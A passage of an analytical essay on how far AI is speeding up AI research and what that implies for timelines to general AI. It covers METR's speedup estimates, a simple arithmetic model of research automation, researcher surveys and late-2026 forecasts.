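OpenAI has mostly disclosed what its models can do rather than how much they speed up its research. The two milestones it reported in the autumn, the automated research intern and GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating for self-improvement, don't imply a particular pace of progress. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI in 2026, but according to Bot Mutiny, they were testing how the company monitors its AI agents.

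Google DeepMind's clearest figure is still the 1 percent that AlphaEvolve saved in training Gemini. The gain was measured for one system on one part of the work, so it is weak evidence about researchers' overall productivity.

The evidence for a doubling therefore comes from one company. METR's estimate of 1.4 is for all developers together, so it can't be used to work out how much OpenAI or Google has sped up. Anthropic may be ahead in using AI for research, or it may just have been the first to let an evaluator see its records.

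### Faster research with the same people in charge

METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic also reports large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue, in both engineering and research. If METR's estimate is roughly right, progress doubled with models that are weak at choosing goals, which critics consider the hardest part of the job.

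This is strong evidence against one version of the critics' view, which holds that AI can't help much until it has good judgment because judgment is too closely tied to everything else. The researchers' account to METR suggests that AI can help sooner because, when code takes little effort to write, researchers can apply the judgment they already have to many more experiments.

The acceleration so far is much weaker evidence about whether AI could do research without people. It all happened with people supplying the direction, so it can't show how good the research would be if they stopped. A company can double its pace by automating the work that was easiest to hand over and still have made little progress on automating the rest.

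The same problem affects forecasts based on the automation figures. In Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which Mowshowitz quotes, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks will be automated at the same rate as the earlier ones. Anthropic presumably automated the easier tasks first, which is a reason to expect the rest to take longer.

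But people have also misjudged which tasks are hard. In late 2025, Claude failed at most open-ended programming problems, where the engineer often doesn't know what the answer will look like. Half a year later, it succeeded at three-quarters of them. Anyone who had said those problems required general intelligence would have had to revise that view.

Anthropic argues that acceleration would keep compounding even if Claude never acquired good research taste. People would spend most of their time setting directions, which is a small fraction of the work, and each person would steer far more research than before. The company also concedes that human review could become the bottleneck once Claude writes code faster than people can check it. Setting directions could become a bottleneck too. A researcher who used to choose one experiment a week and now has to choose thirty will either choose less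 carefully or leave some of the choices to Claude.

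## What the argument for short timelines loses, and what it keeps

If AI speeds up research that humans direct, general AI will come sooner, whether or not AI could do the research alone. According to the one-threshold argument, research will speed up further once AI can do all of it. Simple arithmetic can separate the two effects.

### The shortcut in years

Let *T_R* be the date when AI can do all of AI research. Let *T_G* be the date when AI could do most other work if automated researchers never helped to build it. Let *d* be the time that automated researchers, starting at *T_R*, would need to build AI that can do this other work. The shortcut then saves:

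*years saved = T_G − (T_R + d)*

If the result is negative, the shortcut saves no time. Because *d* can't be negative, it never saves more than *T_G − T_R*. All the dates in this table are invented.

| Case | *T_R* | *T_G* | *d* | AI can do most other work | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research needs only part of general intelligence | 2032 | 2040 | 1 year | 2033 | 7 |
| The same, but other work is slow to learn | 2032 | 2040 | 5 years | 2037 | 3 |
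| Research is nearly AI-complete | 2039 | 2040 | 1 year | 2040 | 0 |
| Research is nearly AI-complete, and general AI is close | 2029 | 2030 | 1 year | 2030 | 0 |

The critics' reply removes the shortcut, but it doesn't show that timelines are long. If AI research is AI-complete, *T_R* can't come long before *T_G*, but this doesn't determine either date. Critics usually assume that *T_G* is distant and conclude that *T_R* is too. But if they became convinced that AI would soon take over all of AI research, they would have to conclude that general AI was also close.

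### What partial automation saves

Suppose that ten years of work remain before AI can do most jobs, at the pace of progress before AI began to help. If people using AI double that pace and hold it there, five years remain, even if full automation of research needs general intelligence. At the lowest and highest of METR's estimates for Anthropic, 1.1 and 2.9 times the old pace, 9.1 and 3.4 years remain. If the pace started at double the old one and then doubled every two years, less than three years would remain.

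Full automation can also save less time if AI has already sped up research before reaching that point. In the table's first case, counting from the start of 2027, *T_R* is 5 years away and *T_G* is 13. If progress toward both is twice as fast, they are 2.5 and 6.5 years away, and the gap between them shrinks from eight years to four.

This arithmetic holds only if AI doubles the pace of all the remaining work, not just the well-specified tasks on which METR measured that speedup. If half of the ten years were work that AI doesn't speed up, such as finding a new way for models to learn, 7.5 years would remain. A laboratory would also have to sustain the doubled pace for years.

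### From AI research to other work

The size of *d* depends on how easily an automated researcher, or the models it builds, could learn other jobs. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on automating AI research for people from frontier labs, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants disagreed about this. Some thought it obvious that AI that was very good at AI research would also succeed at many other tasks. Others expected each new field to require a costly effort to gather data and adapt the models.

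The main reason to expect a short delay, given by Dwarkesh Patel, is that methods for training AI tend to be general. The Transformer, for example, turned out to be good at generating images as well as at translation. Researchers first got reasoning models to work on school mathematics and simple programming, and the same models are now useful in many fields. Patel adds that improving training data has mostly needed no expertise outside machine learning. In his view, GPT-6 is still worse than people at most jobs, but it does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did. He expects automated researchers to make an equally large improvement in a single year.

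One obstacle is private data. A frontier lab has records of its own researchers' work but not of how an insurance company settles claims. A frontier lab researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said that the labs have "incredibly less domain expertise in every other field apart from AI". The researcher expected the labs to sell their models to companies that have the expertise, which would take longer than automating those fields directly.

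AI could also automate a laboratory's research without having the physical skill to rewire a house. The lack of physical skill may not hold AI back for long, because robots can learn many tasks in simulation. Even Ege Erdil, who has fairly long timelines, expects that in 2027 AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Feedback can also be slow. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that a biology laboratory can take months or years to show that a new drug works. Toner and colleagues call the general problem serial experimentation, meaning that even the best experts have to see the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

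But human drug developers also have to wait for experiments. To do the same job, AI only has to learn as much as they do from the same few projects. The same applies to private data, since a new claims handler learns from a few months of files. Both obstacles are serious mainly if AI needs far more examples than people do, so much of the dispute about *d* is about sample efficiency, or how well a system learns a new task from limited data.

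Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects AI's weakness at learning from little data to disappear fairly quickly once automated researchers start work. Those researchers could at least measure their progress, for instance by timing how long a model takes to master a video game it has never seen, as Patel suggests. If fixing the weakness requires a new approach to AI, though, they would need the kind of originality that critics doubt they will have.

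### Sudden change outside the laboratory

Daniel Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that other jobs will be automated later than AI research but more abruptly. Frontier labs are constantly trying to automate this one job, so they pick up any easy gain almost immediately, and automation advances steadily. Until AI research is automated, they have little reason to work on teaching or fiction, except to earn or raise money. Afterward, they can apply a much stronger research operation to everything else. Paleka expects that for a year or two before AI research is automated, public models will perform well below their potential on unrelated tasks.

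Paleka wrote this in 2025, when coding agents were the only competent agents on sale. If he is right, part of the gap between *T_R* and *T_G* comes from what companies choose to work on. AI could master research years before teaching even if teaching were no harder to learn, so a teacher who saw little change would have poor evidence that the job was safe. Erdil and Barnett predicted the opposite order in 2025, with most other jobs automated first.

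Paleka's reasoning also implies a longer *d* than Patel's. He expects fewer broad improvements than training on internet text produced, because the abilities models still lack are more specialized and less related to one another. Automated researchers might therefore have to work on each of the other jobs separately, though they could work on many at once.

### What researchers expected between 2016 and 2025

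AI researchers used to place their own job among the last that AI would automate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first of a series of surveys of these researchers by the research group AI Impacts. They gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years, but thought it would take 120 years to reach an even chance of automating all jobs. If AI could do every task better than people, it could presumably do every job, so the wording of the questions must account for much of the 75-year difference.

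In the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the forecast dates for all tasks and all jobs were still about 70 years apart. The 774 people who answered the question about all jobs gave a combined date of 2116, compared with 2164 a year earlier. They were told to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt. They had also just been asked about four particular occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, which may have made them think of difficulties that "all tasks" did not bring to mind. Because the forecasts change by decades with the wording, they are poor evidence for either side.

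In 2024 Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers about how far AI would automate their work within five years. Two predicted that agents would write code and run experiments from a plain description, and agents were doing this about two years later. Two others expected little effect on research, and one researcher called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper bound. All eight expected engineering to be automated first, so they disagreed mostly about how soon.

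One of the pessimists thought that research, mathematics and top-notch software engineering all depended on an ability that language models lacked, which was finding the simplest truth in messy data. AI has since become excellent at mathematics and programming, but its judgment about what to research has lagged behind. These abilities were evidently more separate than they had seemed, which is a reason to be cautious about any claim that one missing ability holds back everything.

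Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They had invited 182 and found some of the participants through their own contacts, so the sample is not representative. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

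Most of the frontier lab researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often thought it would require conceptual breakthroughs. The lab researchers had seen rapid progress first-hand and had watched earlier objections fail. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a frontier lab, and a company that depends on investors has reasons to exaggerate. Academics have the opposite incentive. One participant said colleagues might deride anyone who raised the subject as "a bit of a crackpot".

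One lab researcher predicted that METR's time horizon would reach 40 hours after about five more doublings of roughly four months each, which points to the spring of 2027. The horizon was 27 hours in November 2026, slightly ahead of that schedule. A startup founder, whose view was closer to the critics', suggested that models would have to become less uneven in ability before they could truly improve themselves, because otherwise they could get stuck wherever they lacked competence.

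### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecast timelines became much shorter after METR's report on Anthropic. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13 he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

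Patel now thinks *T_R* requires less generality than he used to believe, largely because of AI's results in mathematics. He accepts that AI has shown little ability to ask powerful questions or find new fields, but points out that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He also thinks the lack matters less in AI research, because laboratories mainly want methods that work, while mathematicians value new concepts for their own sake.

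The AI Futures Project changed its forecast even faster. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches this milestone when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

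In November, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They would count this milestone as reached when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. It is slightly easier to reach than full automation, because people might still add something to what the AI does. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, so they expect *d* to be short.

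Their own model had put a low probability on the acceleration that changed their minds. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the August version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Their new dates come from several methods and range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods extend recent trends in research taste, labour uplift or the share of work that AI leads, so they assume that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

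Other forecasters are more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below half. In a debate that Patel hosted on November 27, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, presumably of work in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of experts predicted when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

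| Forecaster | AI can do AI research | AI can do most other work |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Probably in 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (white-collar work) |
| Mowshowitz | A little under 50% chance in 2027 | Quickly afterwards |
| Patel | Within a couple of years | By 2030 |
| Erdil | No separate date | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | No separate date | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

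Recent experience favours the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But these forecasts were about how fast AI improves. Nobody has yet watched an automated researcher try to master other work, so estimates of *d* have no track record.

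### Disagreements that are not about generality

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks the main crux for superintelligence is the step from automating research to automating all other work. He points out that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. That evidence should not change the minds of people who expected progress to stall before AI mastered other fields. This disagreement is about generality, as is the one between the academics and the lab researchers over whether AI research needs conceptual breakthroughs.

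Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the chance of a software-only singularity, the runaway improvement of AI software on existing chips. Erdil puts it at 10 to 20 percent within three years, and Kokotajlo above 50 percent. The chance depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how far labour can replace experiments, so they could disagree about it even if they agreed on which abilities AI research requires.

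Another dispute is about how to measure how much AI speeds up researchers. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each of Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 98 percent of them, or 91 percent of its experiment compute, than give up frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates from these answers an uplift of only about 1.3. The uplift over having no AI must be larger, since GPT-5.2 was already useful, but the answers still suggest that forecasts based on employees' own reports of their speed will be too early.

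Forecasters also make different assumptions about politics. The AI Futures Project's dates would be later if companies or governments deliberately slowed development, as its members want them to.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will bring the two sides together before the outcome is clear, because each side can explain away unwelcome results. Their example is that models struggled in 2025 to use a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics of fast progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while optimists blamed the software that connected the models to the computer. Agents now use computers every day, so the optimists were right that the problem would soon pass. When AI automates a large share of research tasks, sceptics can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

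Some of the indicators that Toner and colleagues propose would still be informative. A laboratory could report what share of its experiment compute goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people, which would indicate how much its leaders trust AI's research taste. It could also record whether researchers keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do as AI takes over the old kinds. If they do, *T_R* will keep receding even while progress is fast.

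The best evidence on *d* would be whether models need less data to learn an unfamiliar job as AI takes over more of the research. A laboratory could test this now by giving successive models the same few months of files from an insurance company and comparing how well they handle new claims.

Strategy and leadership, which includes setting directions and running whole research campaigns, is the hardest part of AI research to measure in advance. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for it. AI can't fully automate the research without this ability, and they warn that evidence of progress on it may appear only shortly before full automation.
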